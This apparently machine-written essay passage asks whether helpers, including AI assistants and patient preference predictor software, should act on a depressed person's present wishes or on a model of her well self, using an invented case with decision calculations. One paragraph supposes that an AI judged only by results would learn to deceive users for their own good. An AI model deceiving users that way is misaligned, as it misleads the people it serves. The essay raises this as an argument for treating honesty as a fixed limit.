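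Many depressed people also want to recover. This is a stronger reason than regret to consult the well version of them, because they have the wish now. When Mara says she wants to feel like herself again, consulting the well Mara respects her present wish, but only as far as that wish goes. She may want to sleep, enjoy food and stop feeling afraid without wanting back last year's ambition or her old impatience with slow colleagues.

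The third reason is that beliefs change with mood, as Miranda and colleagues found when they tested patients at their best and worst times of day. An outlook that depends on the time of day poorly represents what someone thinks on reflection. But good moods shift beliefs too, so this is an argument for consulting Mara across a range of moods. It favors her well self because that self has a wider and steadier range than her depressed self.

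### Reasons not to

A model that relies on the well Mara for everything will include a healthy person's mild overconfidence. The helper can largely solve this by relying on her for wishes and on the records for facts, but some wishes still rest on flattering beliefs. The well Mara may want to apply for a headship, for example, because she overestimates how well she gets on with parents.

A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, probably Yudkowsky, imagines a version of himself who is addicted to heroin and thinks heroin is a wonderful idea. He doesn't want that opinion to count as a reason to give him the drug. He would have his present values judge possible future states, without taking each future self's cravings at face value. This sounds right for a healthy person thinking about addiction, and she could use the same rule to discount what she would say in a depressive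 episode. But if Mara is already depressed, her present values are the depressed ones, and the rule would let them judge her recovery. She might decide that she was deluded last year, when she was well, just as he thinks the addict is deluded. To get the right answer in both cases, a helper needs some independent reason to trust the healthy outlook, and the rule doesn't supply one.

Consulting the well self can also be disrespectful to the person who is there now. Mara has her own view of the winter, and may have learned things from it that she didn't know last year. If her friend keeps saying "that's the depression talking", she may reasonably conclude that nothing she says will count. This is also likely to harm someone who already thinks she is worthless. The friend can reduce the insult by distinguishing between thinking that Mara's present wishes don't serve her well, as everybody sometimes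 thinks about their friends, and acting against those wishes.

Some people have no well version of themselves to consult, like the woman who has been depressed since she was twelve. When the illness fluctuates, the problem is milder, but a helper can still find a well month to support almost any answer.

### Accuracy or flourishing instead

Two papers from 2026 offer AI designers a way to avoid some of these choices. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI systems shouldn't simply follow people's combined preferences. They propose a fixed minimum, under which a system should aim to be competent at solving the user's problem within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the law. Systems could adapt to people's differing values above that minimum. Kazeev and Phan describe the minimum as what people would hope for in an AI if they reflected on it. This is similar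 to extrapolated volition, though they list the limits of Yudkowsky's proposal among the six objections they answer.

They also discuss positive illusions. A system that judged its actions only by their results would learn to deceive people for their own good, because people try harder when they overrate their chances. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a limit that no benefit can outweigh. Within that limit, the system can choose what to emphasise and when to say it, as an honest doctor can. An assistant could start with the part of Mara's results that went well, but it couldn't falsely tell her that her pupils did best in the school, even if the well Mara would have believed it and felt better.

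This gives a designer a firm reason to correct Mara's facts, in either direction, and rules out pleasing her by agreeing that she is worthless. It gives no guidance on her ideal. Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine what counts as success. If Mara's goal is to ask nothing of anybody, an assistant could be accurate, honest and lawful while helping her arrange a life in which she sees no one.

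Laukkonen and colleagues do give AI the positive aim of supporting human flourishing. In the research they draw on, flourishing covers physical and mental health, satisfaction with life, meaning and purpose, character, and close relationships. This would give an assistant a reason to encourage Mara to see her doctor and her friends, regardless of what she currently wants. Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that this can become paternalism, especially if a system has hidden values and presents its nudges as kindness. They want people to define well-being for themselves, and they distinguish guidance that users have consented to from goals that someone else imposes.

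Depression makes the distinction harder to apply. Consented guidance, as they describe it, helps users align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals. Mara's immediate action might be to call a friend, and her higher-order goal is to need nobody. An assistant that followed this description literally would talk her out of the call.

### Using the well self only with present agreement

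Under a fourth rule, based on consent, the helper models Mara as she would be when well, but acts on the model only where the present Mara would agree to it once someone explained it to her. This is roughly Yudkowsky's advice for friends.

The rule answers several of the objections. Mara can't complain that the helper has replaced her with someone else. She can accept the well self's view of the doctor's appointment and reject its view of her career, so the helper doesn't have to decide which parts of last year's outlook were healthy. It even works for the woman with no well self, who can say which changes she would welcome. How it compares with the other rules depends on the person:

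| | As she is | Facts corrected | Well self | Well self, with present agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild episode, wants to recover | Mostly reliable | Fixes most errors | Probably adds little | Close to the well self, with her consent |
| Severe episode, can't picture recovery | Refuses help | May still refuse | Probably accepts help | Falls back on her refusal |
| Depressed since childhood | The only outlook she has had | Helps with facts only | The helper has to invent it | She chooses the changes |

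The middle row shows the rule's main weakness. A person whose illness prevents her from seeing the point of treatment will also reject the well self's argument for it, so the rule gives the well self no influence where it would matter most. That may be acceptable for everyday decisions. For treatment decisions, the law already provides a limit, because doctors may act without a patient's agreement if she lacks decision-making capacity. If she has previously written down her wishes for a severe episode, the helper can treat them as agreement given in advance.

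Agreement can also be unreliable. Mara doesn't want to be any trouble, so she may say yes to whatever a kind friend proposes and then feel that she has failed when she can't do it. A friend who wants to know what she thinks should make it easy for her to refuse, for instance by offering two acceptable options, and should notice whether she adds anything of her own to the plan.

When the friend asks also matters. Attitudes soften when mood improves, so the friend could get a yes by waiting for Mara's best hour. There is a case for this, since Mara thinks most like her well self then. But a friend who picks that hour because Mara is most likely to agree, and who would have ignored a no, isn't seeking her agreement. The friend could guard against this by asking again on an ordinary day and accepting the second answer if Mara has changed her mind.

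An indirect question often works better than asking Mara to endorse her well self. Kazeev and Phan mention asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs were false. The friend could ask, "If your colleague really did want to take those classes, would you let her?" Mara can answer without conceding that she is wrong about her colleague or that her opinions are symptoms. Kazeev and Phan consider such questions only a partial improvement, since people's existing beliefs still influence their answers. If Mara says yes, her refusal depends on a belief about her colleague, which the friend can check by asking the colleague. If she says no, her ideal of asking for nothing doesn't depend on that belief, and arguing about the colleague won't change her mind.

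## A worked case: what to correct and what to leave alone

Mara's four statements need different kinds of evidence, so a helper has to consider each one separately, whichever rule the helper prefers. The figures about Mara and her school are invented.

### Her pupils' results

When her friend asks for a number, Mara puts her pupils' progress at the 25th percentile, meaning that only a quarter of comparable classes learn less. In the school's records, adjusted for where each class started, it is at the 48th.

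Before correcting Mara, the friend should find out how much the records can show. Suppose luck alone typically moves a single class 20 points up or down. A 48 in one year would then be quite compatible with a true 25. An average over four years would typically be off by only 10 points, which makes a true 25 unlikely. But depression impairs concentration, so Mara may have been teaching worse since the autumn, and the average could hide that drop. The friend should look at this term's marks separately.

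If the records hold up, they license a correction to 48. A model of the well Mara might give a different figure. Suppose her healthy colleagues overrate themselves by 12 points on average. A model that made Mara think like them would put her at 60. It would be closer to the truth than she is now, but it would still be wrong, and the difference matters for some decisions:

| Decision | Mara's own estimate (25) | Healthy-style estimate (60) | Accurate estimate (48) |
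|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor new teachers, a role for those above the 55th percentile | No | Yes | No |
| Take a course for teachers below the 30th percentile | Yes | No | No |

Each mistaken estimate leads to one bad decision. On mentoring, Mara's low estimate gives the right answer by luck, and the healthy one doesn't.

If the friend wants to predict what Mara will say about her teaching once she has recovered, 60 is a better guess than 48. If the friend wants to work out what she should do, the model should use 48. The correction to 48 would prove wrong if new results, adjusted the same way, kept coming in near the 25th percentile.

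### Next month

"Nothing good will happen to me next month" is too vague to check, so the friend asks Mara to list 20 pleasant events and estimate the chance that each will happen. Her estimates average 30%, so she expects about six of them, which already contradicts her statement. She also agrees to note each evening what happened and whether she enjoyed it.

Eight of the events happen. This refutes "nothing good", but it is weak evidence that her itemised forecasts were too low. If the events were independent and each had a 30% chance, eight or more would happen in about 23% of months. If eight happened every month for six months, the total would be 48 against an expected 36, and a total at least that high would occur only about 1% of the time if her forecasts were right. After one month, the friend can raise the model's forecasts slightly. After six, the friend can raise them to match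 the record.

Suppose Mara enjoyed only two of the eight events. If she had meant that nothing would feel good, she was nearly right, and the friend should keep the forecast for enjoyment low while raising the forecast for events. The friend should also count the invitations she turned down, since her refusals may partly explain a month with few events.

The correction would be wrong if the raised forecasts were less accurate than Mara's own in the following months. That could happen if the first month included something unusual, such as a wedding.

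### "I am worthless"

Mara has now accepted the records, and a colleague has told her he enjoys her company, but she still says she is worthless. She doesn't think another teacher with poor results and few friends would be worthless.

A model of what Mara thinks on reflection can drop the standard "a teacher like that is worth nothing", because she rejects it when she judges anyone else. It shouldn't give her a high opinion of herself, because she has never expressed one. The friend can tell her that they value her, as long as they present this as their own opinion.

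Mara might object that she is entitled to demand more of herself than of other people. Many conscientious people do this without being inconsistent. But higher standards would explain why she is disappointed with her work, not why failing would make her worthless when it doesn't make a colleague worthless.

Letters from her well years could show that the correction was wrong, if she judged herself by this standard then and defended it. If she also judged other people by it, the friend should leave the matter open. The model then records a harsh view that she seems to hold, and the friend can keep arguing with her about it. The friend should also ask whether she has thought about dying, and get professional help the same day if she has.

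### The wish to ask nothing of anybody

The signs that distinguish a symptom from a value are mixed here. Mara has admired independence since childhood, but she accepted about seven in ten offers of help in the two years before the episode and has accepted one in ten since November.

The evidence therefore supports keeping the ideal and reducing its weight to what it was before November. The model would predict that, if she were well, she would probably accept her colleague's offer to take two of her classes, and that she would want to repay him somehow. It would also keep her refusals, because an acceptance rate of seven in ten means she turns down three in ten.

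If Mara has been sleeping, eating and working normally for several months and still refuses nearly everything, the friend was wrong to treat the extra weight as a symptom. The friend was also wrong if Mara had resented accepting help in those two years and had only been polite.

Suppose instead that Mara's mother also died in November, so the friend can't tell from Mara's history whether grief or the episode changed how she feels about depending on people. The friend should leave that question open and look for an arrangement that Mara can easily undo. The colleague could take the classes for two weeks, and then the friend could ask Mara how it felt.

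### A wish to resign

In February Mara writes a resignation letter. To find out whether her decision depends on a mistake that has already been corrected, the friend should first ask whether she would still resign if her pupils were making average progress. Suppose she says she would.

The friend now has two ways to go wrong. They can help her act on a wish that her well self would reject, or they can override one that her well self would keep. Let *p* be the chance that her well self would reject the wish, *A* the loss from acting on a wish she would reject, and *B* the loss from overriding one she would keep. Then:

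expected loss from acting = p × A

expected loss from overriding = (1 − p) × B

Overriding has the smaller expected loss when pA > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

p > B / (A + B)

Suppose *A* is 30, because she would lose a job she had loved, and *B* is 10, because she would spend extra months in a job she wanted to leave. The threshold is 10/40, or 0.25. Only the ratio of *A* to *B* matters, so the friend can ask how many times worse one mistake would be than the other.

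Suppose the friend estimates *p* at 0.6 from what Mara wanted before she was ill and what she said after an earlier episode. The expected loss is then 18 for acting and 4 for overriding. The estimate needn't be precise, since overriding has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is above 0.25.

As a third option, the friend could ask Mara to keep the letter in a drawer and decide when she has recovered. If recovery is certain to settle the question, the only loss comes from the delay, so waiting is better than overriding when that loss is less than 4. If there is a 40% chance that she will still be ill when the friend asks again, they may face the same choice, with its expected loss of 4, which adds 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 to the expected loss from waiting. Waiting is then best only if the loss from the delay is less than 2.4.

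The answer changes when Mara can reverse the decision, or when overriding her costs more:

| Situation (p = 0.6 throughout) | A | B | Threshold | Loss from acting | Loss from overriding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She resigns for good, and the friend could talk her out of it | 30 | 10 | 0.25 | 18 | 4 | Override |
| The school will hold her post for a year | 3 | 10 | 0.77 | 1.8 | 4 | Act |
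| She has a good offer elsewhere that expires this week | 30 | 60 | 0.67 | 18 | 24 | Act |
| The friend could stop her only by hiding the letter | 30 | 50 | 0.63 | 18 | 20 | Act |

The last row shows that "overriding" covers very different actions. Talking Mara into waiting does her little harm even if she was right to resign, but hiding her letter takes the decision from her, and she may never trust the friend again. *B* has to include these harms.

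*A* and *B* also have to come from the same point of view. *A* is the loss in the case where Mara's well self would reject the wish, so it should measure what the job would be worth to her then. She now puts that loss at 5 because she doesn't care about the job, and using her figure would raise the threshold to 0.67 and make the rule favour resigning. Someone who thinks the well self has no special authority will reject measuring *A* this way, but can still use the calculation to decide how hard to argue with her.

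The rule is unsuitable for a wish to die, because the right response to one doesn't depend on estimating *p*.

### Usual errors

Several mistakes can make *p* look higher than it is, or make overriding someone look more justified.

- *Inferring distortion from the diagnosis.* The diagnosis gives almost no reason to move Mara's 25 in either direction. The records do.
- *Using the wish itself as proof of illness.* Suppose 20 in 100 depressed teachers want to resign, compared with 10 in 100 similar teachers who aren't depressed. About half of the 20 would then probably have wanted to resign anyway, so *p* would be nearer 0.5 than 1. A helper who thinks that only an ill person would want to leave has made *p* equal to 1 before looking at any evidence.
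- *Treating cheerfulness as accuracy.* On a good day Mara may say that her pupils are at the 60th percentile. The friend will be relieved to hear it, but the records still say 48.
- *Counting later gratitude as consent.* If Mara thanks the friend in June for hiding her letter, this is evidence that her well self rejects the wish. It doesn't show that she agreed in February, and the friend couldn't have known then that she would be grateful.

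Someone who wants a friend or doctor to overrule her can consent in advance. Without that consent, the law does little to prevent harms like resigning. Ruhr University Bochum (2023) quotes medical ethicist Matthé Scholten as saying that the hurdles for compulsory treatment are high, and that social and financial damage patients later regret often happens before they are met. He is mainly concerned with mania, during which people may spend a great deal of money.

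*Self‐binding directives for mental health treatment* describes an unusual South Australian rule about such consent. A person can specify which symptoms or behaviours show that her decision-making capacity is impaired, and her directive takes effect when they appear. The law covers mental health treatment and wouldn't stop anyone from resigning, but Mara could make a similar informal arrangement with her friend. For example, she could agree to hold any resignation letter for a month if she has cancelled two doctor's appointments in a row. The friend could then rely on her agreement instead of guessing whether she would be grateful.

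### Software that predicts a patient's wishes

Some bioethicists want software to estimate what patients would choose when they can't decide for themselves, for example because they are in a coma. A relative usually has to choose as the patient would have, which lawyers and doctors call substituted judgment. Relatives often get it wrong. *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (Starke and Jox, 2024) cites research with hypothetical cases in which fewer than 70% of relatives predicted the patient's preference correctly.

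*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea of a "patient preference predictor" to 2007 and its formal proposal, by Annette Rid and David Wendler, to 2014. They suggested surveying many people about imagined medical situations and estimating a patient's wishes from the answers of people similar in age, education, religion and other traits. Critics objected that this treats patients as members of groups and ignores their own reasons.

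In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a version called the P4 to meet this objection. They would fine-tune a large language model, which means training it further on a smaller body of text, in this case text from the patient. This could include emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires. Relatives and doctors could then ask the model what the patient would probably want.

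In April 2026 its proposers had not yet finished a prototype, so the evidence comes from related systems. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first working predictor based on machine learning, which Starke and Jox, earlier critics of the P4, helped to develop. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The three models used demographic data, data likely to be in medical records, and richer information about the person's preferences. All three did better than the participants' own partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. That figure is less impressive if most participants gave the same answer. For example, if 65% had wanted resuscitation, always guessing "yes" would have been right 65% of the time.

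*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) is less encouraging for language models. It gave them 20 examples of a person's moral choices and asked them to predict that person's other choices, but the examples led to little or no systematic improvement. A simple statistical model trained on the same 20 examples was right about 82% of the time when people had to choose, and 76% when they could also be undecided, so the examples held enough information, but the language models failed to use it.

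Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, answer their critics partly by citing a study that built simulations of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues compare this with the accuracy of relatives, but the 85% is relative to people's own consistency, so the two figures measure different things. If people repeated their own answers 80% of the time, the simulations would be right about 68% of the time. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that the simulations were given the whole interview when answering. A fine-tuned model would have to rely on patterns learned from years of messages, which she expects to work less well.

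Her main argument is a dilemma. If a patient's writings contain evidence of what the patient wanted, relatives should read it themselves. If the writings contain no such evidence, the model will fill the gap with what people in general tend to say, in a voice that sounds like the patient's. Starke and Jox share this worry. For a depressed person, filling the gap this way would amount to modelling her as the average healthy person without telling anyone.

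The dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which a person's writings contain hundreds of weak hints about a preference but no clear statement of it. In principle, a model could combine these hints better than a tired relative could. The kidney study gives some reason to doubt that current models do.

### Which months the software should learn from

Mara can speak for herself, so the P4 wasn't designed for her. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* argues that software must not replace a patient's current account when she can take part. Still, anyone who trained a P4 on a person with a history of depression would have to decide which period of that person's life to use.

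Earp and colleagues aim to predict the values a patient held when she was "last autonomous". They also want to avoid reproducing choices that came from weakness of will, irrational fears or temporary emotional states, such as a refusal of all injections because of a fear of needles. These two aims can conflict in depression. Mara probably still has decision-making capacity, so if she lost it in an accident in February, her last autonomous wishes would be the ones she held that month, which might also be the product of a temporary state. A depressive episode lasts for months, and Earp and colleagues give no rule for when a state that long counts as temporary.

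They also count it as an advantage that a P4 could learn from a patient's most recent weeks or months, when relatives may not have seen her. For Mara, those are the worst months to learn from. Suppose she writes 100 messages a month and has been ill for three months after five years of being well. If the model learns from all her messages, 300 of the 6,300, or about 5%, are ones she wrote while depressed. If it learns only from the last six months, half are.

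Earp and colleagues would let people exclude old material that no longer reflects them, such as social media posts from more than ten years ago. What Mara asks to exclude will depend on whether she is well or depressed when she asks. She might exclude material from this winter when she is well, and material from last year when she is depressed, because she thinks she was smug then. A designer who follows whichever request came last unintentionally favours one of these judgments over the other.

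Dates would help a reader see this. Marchegiani points out that fine-tuning strips out when someone made a remark, to whom, and whether the speaker was joking or upset. She proposes a "patient preference retriever", which would search a person's writings and show relatives the person's exact words with the date, source and context, sorted into those for and against a treatment. A relative who found ten refusals of help, all from after November, could draw their own conclusion. But a date shows only when the person wrote something, and relatives may not know when the person was depressed. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) describes a mother who projected a happy image to her friends. Someone like her could post cheerfully throughout a depressive episode.

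Asking people directly has the same difficulty. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a version that learns from a person's answers to imagined scenarios and tracks how priorities such as comfort, independence and "burden on others" shift from one scenario to the next. Mara would probably give "burden on others" far more weight in February than she did a year ago. The software could collect her answers both when she is depressed and when she is well, and store them separately.

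That seems the best approach for written records too. A designer could train one model on what Mara wrote when well and another on what she wrote during the episode, and show relatives both predictions when they differ. On questions about her wishes, the first model deserves more weight, with the same exceptions as for any reliance on her well self. Neither model should supply facts about her present circumstances, which relatives can check.

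Researchers could also use depression to test such software. As Starke and Jox observe, nobody can check a prediction about the end of life afterwards. But most people recover from a depressive episode, and Earp and colleagues propose comparing predictions with what patients say before they lose capacity and after they regain it. Researchers could train a model only on what volunteers wrote before an episode, have it predict their answers to a set of questions, and ask them those questions during the episode and again in remission. Some predictions would not match the answers, however good the model was. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in ways nobody could predict.
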